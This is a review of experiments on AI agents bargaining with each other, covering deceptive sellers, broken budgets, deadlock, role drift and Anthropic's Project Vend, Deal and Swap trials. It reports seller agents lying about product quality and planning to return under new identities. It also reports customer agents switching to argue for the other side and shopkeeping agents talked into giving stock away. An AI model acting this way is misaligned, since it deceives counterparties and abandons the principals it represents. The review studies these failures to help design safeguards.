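In the second version of the market, a seller can deposit 8 dollars as a warranty (the paper calls it a warrant) on a product it advertises as high quality. A buyer can pay 1 dollar to challenge the description and receives the deposit if the description was false. The dishonest seller then loses 2 dollars overall, and the buyer ends up 3 dollars ahead. If buyers challenge false descriptions with probability q, a seller who lies under a warranty earns 6 − 8q dollars on average. This is less than the 4 dollars from honest high-quality sales when q exceeds one quarter.

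The averages from five runs of each version were:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of falsely described products | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | 776 | 1,485 |

False descriptions fell from about 13 per cent of sales to 3 per cent, but sellers could still offer goods without a warranty.

Before the agents acted, the researchers also asked them about their plans. With ratings alone, every seller planned to exploit the end of the market, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it, and 63 per cent planned to return under a new identity. The questions may have given the agents some of these ideas, but sellers did deceive buyers, according to the sales figures.

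Lei and colleagues then placed messages about financial trouble in a channel that the sellers shared. When the messages described rising platform fees or a debt crisis, sellers with warranties made an average of zero or one false sale. When they described a price war, the average was 8.0, close to the 9.8 for sellers with ratings alone. The results varied widely between runs, so the difference between the kinds of pressure may not be reliable. Sellers with ratings alone made far fewer false sales in all these tests than in the earlier one, which had no shared channel, so the communication itself may have changed their behaviour, whatever the messages said.

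The warranty protects a buyer's agent even if the agent cannot detect a lie, which could help against persuasive counterparties. Similarly, a shop might ask a buyer for a deposit before considering a claim such as "I will order fifty chairs next month." The deposit would not help against a buyer that keeps repeating a low offer, since the offer contains no false claim.

### Does competition protect the agent?

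An agent that collects several independent offers before it decides is well protected against a single persistent counterparty. It can compare that counterparty's demand with a real alternative and leave, even if it doesn't recognise a manipulative tactic. The experiments cast doubt on whether current agents do this reliably without help from software. In *Magentic Marketplace*, agents tended to contact few businesses and accept the first proposal, and longer lists of options made their choices worse.

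An agent that bargains with more sellers has more chances to accept a losing deal, just as it does when sessions are reopened. It may also face tougher opponents, because the sellers that win its business could be the most persuasive rather than the cheapest.

Ratings can also let a counterparty threaten to post a false review. Suppose the purchasing program offers 36 dollars for the chair and makes this threat in case the shop refuses. If the review would cost the shop 10 dollars in later sales, the shop would do better to accept the offer and lose 4 dollars, provided the buyer kept its word. The threat lowers the shop's reservation price from 40 dollars to 30. None of these simulations tested such a threat, and a shop that gave in might attract many more threats.

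Whether competition helps agents resist persistent counterparties also remains untested. An experiment could give a target agent one, three or ten counterparties while keeping the best available price the same. In half the sessions, one counterparty would repeat the same poor offer after each refusal. The experimenters would also vary whether the agent saw rival offers before it answered. If the persistent counterparty won fewer deals only when the agent could see rival offers, comparing offers probably protected the agent. If it won more deals as the number of counterparties grew, the larger market would have made the agent easier to exploit.

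## Transcript studies: what goes wrong when both sides are language models

A session's final price can show that an agent did badly, but the conversation often shows how. Some researchers therefore read their agents' transcripts or have another language model classify them. The counterparties in these studies were ordinary language models, and nobody told them to wear the other side down. Many sessions still went wrong, some because an agent conceded too easily and others because neither agent stopped.

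### Every model as buyer and seller

Zhu and colleagues collected the real retail prices of 100 products (40 vehicles, 30 electronic devices and 30 properties). Wholesale costs are rarely public, so GPT-4o estimated them. Nine models bargained over 50 of these products, each playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. With five budgets per product, this made 9 × 9 × 50 × 5 = 20,250 sessions.

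One product was a Toyota Camry with a retail price of 26,995 dollars and an estimated wholesale cost of 21,596. The five budgets for it were:

| Budget level | Rule | Buyer's budget in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 × retail price | 32,394 |
| Retail | retail price | 26,995 |
| Mid | halfway between retail and wholesale | 24,296 |
| Wholesale | wholesale cost | 21,596 |
| Low | 0.8 × wholesale cost | 17,277 |

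With the lowest budget, no price satisfies both sides' limits, so the buyer should reject the deal.

The buyer speaks first, and only the buyer can end the session before the 30-round limit, by accepting or rejecting. A seller that has named its final price can therefore only repeat or lower it, so it is in a weaker position than a shop whose agent can walk away.

### Broken limits and inflated prices

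The table gives the share of all sessions in which each model broke its limit:

| Model | Paid over budget as buyer | Sold below wholesale cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
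| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These averages cover all budgets, but no model overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price. All the overspending happened in the other three fifths of sessions, where Qwen2.5-7B must have overspent about 20 per cent of the time.

Sales below cost were most common when the buyer's budget was lowest. Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss in almost 18.5 per cent of those sessions. o4-mini sold at a loss only at that budget level, and its rate there works out to about 1.6 per cent.

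The low-budget sessions resemble a purchasing program repeatedly offering 36 dollars for an office chair that the shop can return for 40. Zhu and colleagues write that o4-mini occasionally capitulated under extreme price pressure, but they do not report the round in which the losing deals closed. A seller that accepted in round two made a different mistake from one that gave in after twenty refusals, and only the second case would suggest that the buyer's persistence worked.

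Models that bargained better tended to have fewer failures overall (a correlation of −0.67). But o3, the best bargainer of the nine, went over budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. All nine models are now old, and the flagship models in Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment made no losing deals against copies of themselves.

Buyers running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models paid more than the retail price when they had large budgets, while those running on the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not. In a common pattern in the transcripts, the seller asks early on what the buyer can spend, then quotes a price near the buyer's answer. The buyer accepts without objecting that the product is listed for less. Such a buyer could pay up to $5,399 above the retail price for the Camry.

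Zhu and colleagues treat the disclosure as a failure to follow instructions. In their summary, the buyer's prompt includes an instruction not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but the full prompt in their appendix does not. Some of these buyers may therefore have answered a question that nothing in their prompt told them to avoid. Either way, the seller needed only one polite question to learn the budget.

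### Buyers that never stop and buyers that stop too soon

In Zhu and colleagues' transcripts, sessions usually ended in deadlock because the buyer kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its final one. Weaker models with low budgets did this most, especially Qwen2.5-7B.

In the office-chair example, the shop's agent might say in round four that 58 dollars is its final price. If the purchasing program may spend only 50, it should leave, but a deadlocked buyer asks for a discount another 26 times. Bargaining theory allows two patient parties to disagree forever if delay does not harm them, but this buyer has nothing to gain by waiting because the shop will not go down to 50.

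With the token counts assumed earlier, a 30-round session costs each side about 19 cents, against about 2 cents for ten rounds. This is a small expense, but the buyer repeats, twenty-odd times, a demand the seller has already refused. A buyer that cannot recognise a final price therefore behaves just like one designed to keep pressing, although nobody intended it to.

Buyers with large budgets often failed in the opposite way, accepting as soon as the seller's price fell below the budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. Zhu and colleagues call this early settlement. The average discount fell as the budget rose, and the highest and lowest averages differed by nearly 9 percentage points.

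Part of that gap follows from the budgets. A Camry buyer with the mid budget needs a discount of at least 10 per cent, and one with the wholesale budget needs at least 20 per cent. Completed deals at these budgets would therefore have bigger discounts even if every buyer bargained equally hard. Comparing the retail and high budgets is fairer, because both allow any price up to the retail price.

Both failures would make sense if the agent used its budget to decide when to stop. It would keep asking while the price was over budget, even if the seller would go no lower, and settle once the price was within budget, even if the seller would go much lower. Deng and colleagues likewise found that Gemini sometimes treated its limit as a target. A principal could reduce the risk by giving the agent a target price based on what similar goods cost and keeping the account balance out of the prompt.

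### Why the seller's model mattered more

With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller and the buyer's model changed.

As a seller, GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same discount to weak buyers as to strong ones. Its concessions depended far more on its own weakness than on the buyer's skill, so a forceful buyer might not have gotten a much larger discount.

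The set-up also gives the seller more influence, because every deal closes at the seller's latest price and only the seller knows the wholesale cost. A strong seller concedes little to anyone, which limits how much a weak buyer can lose. In 39 cases that seven pairs of models all completed, DeepSeek-R1 as seller gave an average discount of 6.1 per cent to a copy of itself and 3.0 per cent to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 as seller gave a discount of 17.4 per cent to DeepSeek-R1.

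Zhu and colleagues report that the GPT-3.5 seller earned 14 per cent less than DeepSeek-R1 did. That figure compares prices paid, and the fall in profit would be much larger. On the Camry, a discount of 6.1 per cent leaves the seller 3,750 dollars above its wholesale cost, while one of 17.4 per cent leaves about 715. The larger discount reduces revenue by 12 per cent and profit by 81 per cent compared with the smaller one.

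Sellers could also lose money by holding out. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per completed sale but closed few deals. GPT-4.1 best balanced profit per sale with the number of deals closed, and earned 13.3 times the total profit of GPT-3.5.

### Emotional instructions and the path of prices

*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) used the same basic set-up to study emotion. It added 250 everyday products, for a total of 350, and kept only the highest and lowest budgets. Each agent's prompt either told it to show one of five emotions (anger, fear, sadness, surprise or happiness) or did not mention emotion. Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself in all 36 combinations of buyer and seller prompts. The newest models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025.

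| Buyer's emotion | Deal | Rejection | Deadlock | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4% | 87.2% | 12.4% | 6.1 |
| Fear | 3.5% | 54.9% | 41.6% | 13.9 |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 59.1% | 34.5% | 11.8 |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 55.7% | 31.2% | 12.7 |
| None | 15.3% | 56.9% | 27.7% | 10.6 |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 30.3% | 40.8% | 13.6 |

In half of these sessions, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so rejection was the right result. Happy buyers rejected only 30.3 per cent of all their sessions. Even if all those rejections came in the impossible sessions, the buyers failed to reject in about 39 per cent of the impossible sessions. Most of those failures must have ended in deadlock, because the agents rarely broke their limits.

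Happy buyers made the most deals but got an average discount of only 10 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the few deals that fearful buyers made. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest deadlock rate of the models, at 45 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest, at 18 per cent.

The instructions that went with each emotion were a poor fit for buyers. Those for anger included "resist aggressive discount requests", and those for fear included protecting margins, but a buyer receives no discount requests and has no margin. Deal rates were similar when the prompt named only the emotion, so the wording probably does not explain the main results.

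A buyer's emotion could reach the seller only through the buyer's messages and offers, yet it changed how quickly the seller's price fell. Luca and colleagues define the concession slope as the average fall in the seller's price per round:

CS = (1/T) × Σ (p(t−1) − p(t)),

where the sum runs from round 1 to the last round, T, p(t) is the seller's price in round t and p(0) is the retail price. The intermediate prices cancel out, so the slope is just the total fall divided by the number of rounds. As a share of the retail price, it was 12.7 per cent with angry buyers and 4.5 per cent with happy ones.

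By this measure, anger looks nearly three times as effective at lowering the seller's price, but sessions with angry buyers were less than half as long. Multiplying each slope by the average number of rounds gives a total fall of about 77 per cent with angry buyers and 61 per cent with happy ones, a much smaller difference. Both totals seem too large for sellers that have to cover a wholesale cost, so the size of the slopes deserves little weight.

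Angry buyers gained almost nothing from these concessions, because they nearly always walked away. A counterparty that sounded angry but stayed to accept the lower price might do better. These experiments cannot show how much better, because the same instruction controlled both the buyer's tone and its decision to leave.

### How each reply shapes the next

When two models bargain, the software keeps a separate transcript for each, storing that model's messages as its replies and the other side's as incoming text. Each model receives the other's finished messages but not its instructions or reasoning.

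If the shop's agent writes, "Wonderful, I'd be delighted to help!", the software adds this line to both transcripts, and the purchasing model bases its reply on a transcript that now includes it. In the text that models learn from, replies often match the tone of the message before them, so a cheerful reply becomes more likely. That reply also enters both transcripts, and each model rereads both lines before writing again. After ten rounds, each model is reading twenty messages in the same tone, while its instructions appear only once.

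Repetition and agreement can build up in the same way. Once a buyer has asked for a discount and the seller has politely declined, the easiest way to continue the transcript is to repeat the exchange. If both agents congratulate each other on a deal, more congratulations become the most natural reply.

Whether a habit grows or fades during a conversation depends on how both sides respond. As a simplified example, suppose each language model answers with 10 per cent more enthusiasm than it has just read. Enthusiasm then grows by a factor of 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 in one round and about 6.7 in ten. If a person replaces one of the models and returns only half the enthusiasm, each round multiplies it by 0.55, and almost none is left after ten. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a tendency too slight to notice in a chat with a person could dominate a conversation between two models.

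The loop can also protect an agent, since its own earlier refusals may steady it, as Huang and Zhang's results suggest.

### Agents that change sides

A more serious form of imitation is role drift, in which an agent gradually adopts its partner's position and stops representing its own side. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) at the software company Salesforce studied this problem in *Echoing*, which is also their name for it.

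In one study, agents booked hotel rooms, bought cars and negotiated supply contracts. Each agent had private instructions, a formula for scoring the outcome and its own tools, such as a seller's inventory search. The researchers tested 22 versions of the customer's agent, each a different combination of model and reasoning setting, against three sellers. GPT-4o then read each completed conversation and identified the first message, if any, that suited the other side's role better than the agent's own.

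In one session, a hotel's agent offered to add late checkout to a room for 20 dollars. The customer's agent replied as if it worked at the hotel, saying it had saved the offer and asking, "Is there anything else I can assist you with today?" The hotel's agent did not question this and booked the room at the higher price.

| Customer's model | Sessions with role drift, lowest and highest of the three markets | Average turn at which drift began |
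|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | about 3 or 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | about 3 or 4 |

Model size does not explain the differences, because the small Llama-3.1-8B drifted in only 11.5 per cent of sessions. Customers' agents drifted more often than sellers' agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training mostly casts a model as the helpful assistant or salesperson, so it has little practice at playing the customer.

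The rates also depend on which model judges the conversations. GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 91 per cent of 150 conversations. But when four models judged the same sample, the share they classified as role drift ranged from 28 per cent for GPT-4o to 46 per cent for GPT-4.1.

The researchers looked for drift only in the 93 per cent of conversations that ended in a completed transaction. A firm that tracked only the number of completed bookings would therefore miss the problem. The paper does not compare prices in sessions with and without drift, so it is unclear how much drift costs the principal.

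In the published examples, a buyer's agent starts talking like the seller, a mistake that can help or hurt the buyer. One car dealer's agent asked 35,500 dollars for a Toyota and 500 more for a backup camera. The customer's agent, now talking like the dealer, offered to include the camera and keep the total at 35,000. The dealer's agent accepted, which saved the customer 1,000 dollars. In a supply session, the seller's catalogue lacked the battery cells the buyer wanted, so the buyer's agent wrote a formal proposal to supply 100,000 of them itself for 320,000 dollars. A firm whose agent sent such a message could end up in a dispute over goods it never had.

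Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that role drift becomes more likely as a conversation grows. Drift began at turn 7.6 on average, and sessions with drift were slightly longer than those without (9.6 turns compared with 8.7). But turn 7.6 is close to the end of such a session, when the agents confirm details and say goodbye. In another hotel example, the customer's agent drifted only after the hotel had confirmed the booking, when no money was at stake. The cause may therefore be the closing stage of a deal, where both sides use similar phrases, rather than the length of the transcript.

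Several remedies did little. Gemini 2.5 Flash still drifted in at least 64 per cent of sessions when the customer's agent was told that it was not responsible for the hotel's success. Models that reasoned before answering drifted in 32.8 per cent of sessions, compared with 37.7 per cent for those that did not, and more reasoning effort made no difference.

One attempt to interrupt the feedback between transcript and reply made things worse. Every few turns, the researchers' software added a reminder of the agent's identity to one of the agent's own past messages. Because of that same feedback, the agent treated the reminders as part of its normal style and began writing similar lines to the other side.

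Asking each agent to state its role in a separate field before writing its message worked better, reducing role drift to about 9 per cent across the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers did not test this on the Gemini models, which included the one that drifted most, so comparing that figure with the overall rates overstates the improvement.

### A manager and a shopkeeper that talked all night

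Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent called Claudius that ran a real business, a small shop in the company's offices. In the project's second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Both agents ran on the same Claude model and wrote to each other in a chat channel.

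Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had been writing to each other all night. The messages had moved from sales figures to "eternal transcendence". In one exchange celebrating revenue of 527 dollars after 12 hours and 47 minutes, the manager announced an ultimate final achievement, and the shopkeeper repeated and praised the manager's phrases and added an ultimate final confirmation of its own.

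The exchange shows that two models can keep each other writing enthusiastic messages for hours with no person taking part. Each message declared the matter complete, but the other agent still replied. The two agents had the same principal and nothing to bargain over, so neither was conceding to a counterparty.

The manager was also a poor check on the shopkeeper's generosity. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after the manager arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic attributes the manager's poor judgement partly to its having the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, with the same blind spots.

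An office-furniture shop could easily repeat this mistake by having a second agent approve every large discount. A buyer's story that persuades the first agent may also persuade a second copy of the same model, particularly when the first agent relays it.

Anthropic eventually stopped the overnight conversations with more forceful prompts. It found that fixed procedures, such as making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before answering a request, helped the business more than the manager did.

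### What a person would interrupt

Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that a person would usually correct an agent that drifted out of its role. A hotel clerk whose guest says "we look forward to welcoming you" would probably ask who is booking the room. The argument is plausible, but they ran no sessions with people for comparison.

A person would probably stop the other failures too. A car buyer who can see the list price would object to a quote 5,000 dollars above it. A shopkeeper who has given a final price three times would turn to another customer, and two colleagues discussing sales targets would eventually go home. Tiredness and boredom make people worse at holding out, but they also end conversations that have stopped being useful. When both sides are programs, someone has to set a rule for when to stop.

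### Turn limits and price checks

| Failure | Limit on turns | Price check in code |
|---|---|---|
| Spending over budget | Little effect | Prevents it |
| Selling below cost | Little effect | Prevents it |
| Paying above the list price | Little effect | Prevents it if the code knows the list price |
| Deadlock | Limits the cost | No effect on its own |
| Early settlement | No effect | No effect |
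| Role drift | Removes some late cases | Blocks only deals outside the limit |
| Endless friendly talk | Stops it | No effect |

A limit on turns has to allow enough of them to reach a deal. A hotel that ended every conversation after turn seven to avoid role drift would cut off many ordinary bookings, which took around nine turns. The limit would also come too late for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which drifted early when they drifted at all.

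Deadlock needs a more specific rule. Code could end the session if the seller repeats the same over-budget price for three rounds. The purchasing program with 50 dollars to spend would then leave the chair shop in round six instead of round 30. The shop's software could apply a similar rule to a buyer that keeps making the same unacceptable offer.

Early settlement is harder to prevent in code because every price involved is within the limit. The buyer could require its agent to make at least one counter-offer, or to collect a second quote before accepting, but neither rule guarantees a good price.

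A price check also depends on extracting the right price. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o to extract only the price of the product and ignore extras. In one example in the prompt, a seller asks 15,500 dollars and offers an extended warranty for another 1,200, and the correct answer is 15,500. If a buyer with a budget of 16,000 took both the product and the warranty, a check that used 15,500 would approve a bill of 16,700. Bergemann and colleagues' separate tool for making offers would avoid some of this confusion if the offer had to include everything the buyer would pay.

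## Trials with real people and goods

Most bargaining experiments use invented goods or prices copied from shops, and the results have no real consequences for anyone. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which Claude agents traded the belongings of Anthropic employees. The employees then handed over whatever their agents had sold.

### A classified market for colleagues

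Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. It paid the budget out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what each person had bought and sold. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers went into their agent's system prompt.

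The agents then advertised, made offers and closed deals in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They wrote in ordinary language, with no set format for offers, and the software gave them turns in random order. Nobody could step in or approve a deal, and Anthropic does not recommend this arrangement outside an experiment.

Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and participants did not learn which one until they had answered a survey about all four.

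In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, from more than 500 listed items. One buyer's agent, playing a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its principal's request, advertised for a bicycle and mentioned that it had up to 100 dollars to spend. A seller's agent offered an old folding bike that needed repairs for about 75 dollars. The buyer offered 55, the seller suggested 65, and the buyer accepted. Like many of the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' transcripts, this one revealed its budget, in this case without being asked by the seller.

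### What a stronger model was worth

The two mixed markets allow a fair comparison of Opus and Haiku because participants received one or the other at random. Opus users completed about two more deals than Haiku users, a large difference given that participants averaged between five and six deals across the four markets.

Most of the extra deals seem to have been purchases. An Opus agent was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell an item, and each person listed about eight items, so each person made roughly half an extra sale. Buying more does not always benefit the principal. One agent in the real market bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

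Opus agents also got better prices. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, and the Opus seller got 3.64 dollars more on average. A broader estimate uses the 161 items that sold at least twice in the four markets and controls for the buyer's and seller's models. By this estimate, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less than a Haiku buyer. Each effect is about an eighth of the mean price of 20.05 dollars. The median price was 12 dollars.

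Opus agents sold to Haiku agents for an average of $24.18 and to other Opus agents for an average of $18.63. That gap is more than twice the estimated effect of changing the buyer's model, probably because the two averages cover different items.

A Haiku agent's lower sale price can reflect a lower asking price or a lack of rival bids, as well as giving way under pressure. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for 65 dollars after asking for 60, because several interested buyers bid the price up. A Haiku agent asked for 40 dollars for the same ruby and sold it for 35 after a buyer talked it down. Of the 30-dollar difference, 20 dollars came from the asking price, 5 from the rival bids and only 5 from Haiku's concession. Anthropic says that Opus agents may also have found better trading opportunities, in which case the price estimates overstate how much better they bargained.

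### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants didn't want the best price. One asked his agent to help him be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", since he would be trading with colleagues. A low price from his agent might be what he wanted. Another, by contrast, told his agent to negotiate hard and make very low first offers.

To test whether such instructions mattered, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the participants who asked for aggressive bargaining. The table compares the effect of those instructions with that of the stronger model. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

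| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points (p = 0.057) | +5.2 points (p = 0.43) |
| Price received as seller | +2.68 dollars (p = 0.030) | +0.95 dollars, allowing for the asking price (p = 0.275) |
| Price paid as buyer | −2.45 dollars (p = 0.015) | +0.56 dollars (p = 0.778) |

Before the adjustment, aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold. But their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average, and Anthropic attributes almost all of the $6 to that. The adjusted figure is hard to interpret because a footnote describes the outcome as the share of the gap between asking price and minimum price that the agent kept, rather than a dollar amount.

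Adjusting for the asking price is also debatable. The adjustment is right if these participants owned more valuable things. But if they named high prices because they meant to bargain hard, it removes some of the effect of their strategy. Participants chose both their prices and their instructions, so the comparison cannot show whether the adjustment is right.

The trial may also have missed effects because its sample was small. Based on a range calculated from the p-value, aggressive buyers could plausibly have paid anywhere from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. A $3.30 saving would be larger than the one from using Opus. The plausible effect on the chance of a sale ranges from a decrease of 8 percentage points to an increase of 18. The trial gives no sign that aggressive instructions helped, but it does not rule out that they helped as much as the stronger model did.

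A buyer with aggressive instructions puts pressure on the seller's agent, but in Anthropic's trial such buyers got no measurable discount. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, forceful prompts were especially good at claiming value. People there wrote whole prompts to win, while Anthropic's employees often added only a line or two about style. Anthropic notes some tension between its result and Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that the way people prompt their agents affects the results.

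### A book exchange that researchers could run again

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) reports a more controlled trial. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books to one another, haggled and agreed on swaps on an open trading floor, aiming to get everyone a book they would enjoy.

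When agents trade books without money, each agent's reservation price is the book it already holds. An agent loses if it swaps that book for one its principal likes less, and it can do so simply by misjudging its principal's taste.

To measure how well the agents understood their principals, Anthropic asked each participant to rank ten books and compared this with the agent's ranking. The two agreed on 61 per cent of pairs, which Anthropic considers surprisingly good after such a short chat. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent ordered about 27 correctly, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Given a random pair of these books, an agent would choose the one its principal liked less 39 per cent of the time, even without pressure from a counterparty.

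Anthropic concludes that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. The duplicate snowboard was the same kind of failure. A shop's bargaining agent has an easier task in this respect because the shop can give it an exact reservation price.

The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times, varying the models and the agents' instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This supports the earlier result and avoids one of its weaknesses, because the researchers set the instructions themselves instead of relying on differences between the people who chose them. But the finding covers only the instructions they tried, and an instruction to repeat one offer forty times might have a different effect from an instruction to be tough.

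### Why participants did not notice worse deals

In the survey after the classified market, participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. On another seven-point scale, satisfaction with individual deals was about 0.2 points higher with Opus, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku.

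The real market used only Opus, so nobody lost goods or money through a Haiku agent. In the mixed markets, participants judged deals that were never carried out. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* nonetheless describes people "stuck with weaker agents" who had no idea that they were losing out.

They also had more information than an ordinary customer would, since the survey showed them their results from all four markets. The price differences were probably too small to stand out. Someone with five Haiku deals would have lost about 13 dollars in total compared with Opus. The goods also differed between markets, and getting a bicycle instead of a plush toy could easily matter more than that loss.

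Second-hand goods also have no list price to compare against. A seller who asked 40 dollars for a ruby and got 35 has no reason to suspect that it could have sold for 65. Deals an agent fails to make are even harder to notice, because there is nothing to rate.

The fairness scale may have hidden some of the difference. If its two ends stood for the seller and the buyer, a Haiku agent's cheap sales and expensive purchases would pull the average in opposite directions and could cancel out. The ranking comparison also had only 28 people, and 20 of them would have had to prefer their Opus results for the difference to count as significant. A moderate preference for Opus could easily have gone undetected.

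Even so, a principal's satisfaction is a poor test of whether an agent is conceding too much. Suppose an office-furniture shop's agent sells a chair for 55 dollars when a better agent would have got 58. The shop sees a completed sale at 15 dollars above its reservation price, and the buyer has no reason to complain.

To detect the 3-dollar shortfall, the shop needs a comparison like Anthropic's. It could randomly assign each buyer to one of two versions of its agent. If prices are spread evenly across a 20-dollar range, about 60 sales through each version would give the shop an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-dollar difference in average price. The shop doesn't need this test to catch sales at a loss, because a price check in code would do that. Its records of each session's offers would show whether an agent sold at a low price because it opened too low or because it conceded later.

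Asking a person to approve each deal might help less than expected. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that option 86 per cent of the time. These choices were judgement calls, often with more than one reasonable answer. A manager can see at once that 36 dollars is below a minimum of 40, but whether to take 55 or hold out for 58 is also a judgement call, and she might defer to the agent there too.

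### How little pressure the agents faced

Both trials used people's real preferences, a considerable advantage over simulations for studying how agents represent people. In a simulation, an agent receives an invented number for what a chair is worth to its principal. Anthropic's agents had to work from a short conversation instead, and some of their worst results came from that.

The trials are much weaker evidence about the effects of pressure. The participants were colleagues, many of the goods cost about as much as lunch, and the agents ran on one developer's models. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make its classifieds market especially competitive or adversarial. The random turns also made it harder for agents to persist, because an agent could not repeat a demand until the software chose it again, and by then another buyer might have made a better offer.

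These agents also did not face a counterparty optimised against them. Wang and colleagues used such a counterparty in simulation, and a week of friendly trading could not have revealed the kind of weakness they found.

People who set out to exploit an agent can get much further. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory. This anecdote is about human persuasion, so it doesn't measure how often agents concede to programs. But it shows that people can talk an agent into giving away all the real stock it handles, and a program could try the same tactics at any hour.

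Researchers could test such a program directly by using Anthropic's method of rerunning a market. They could copy a trading floor, keep every principal's goods and preferences the same, and compare runs with and without a script that repeats the same poor offer. Employees would not have to give up anything, because the extra runs would not lead to real exchanges.

### Bargaining between different firms' agents

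In both trials, one company supplied the agents for every side and wrote the rules. Firms that bargain with each other would use different models, keep their instructions private and have more money at stake. None of the sources cited here reports how often deployed agents concede when they bargain with another firm's agent.

The 2026 literature still treats such bargaining largely as a prospect. In the November essay *Who governs the swarm?*, the researcher Andrea Baronchelli (2026) describes agents from different people and organisations negotiating prices with one another as "what comes next". He expects most of these exchanges to happen unobserved, so that people will see only the outcome. If he is right, principals will have even less information than Anthropic's employees, who could compare four sets of results.

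*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a rapidly growing literature on buyer and seller agents in simulated marketplaces. It also cites a live study in which seller-side AI shopping assistants increased sales and reduced returns. Those results do not measure concessions, since an assistant would sell more whether it explained the products well or gave every customer a discount.

Some technical standards for trade between firms' agents already exist. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists standards that let an agent reach a service, pay for it, and check another agent's identity and past behaviour, but none for deciding who gets the goods when several agents want them. The identity standard could help a shop enforce a limit on sessions.

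A firm could calculate its own concession rates if it recorded the reservation price alongside each session's offers. It would have good reason not to publish them, because a buyer who knew that the firm's agent usually came down by a third would open lower and wait. Independent researchers could avoid this problem by collecting records from several firms and publishing only combined figures. To study persistence, they would have to report results for ordinary counterparties separately from results for those that kept repeating a refused offer.
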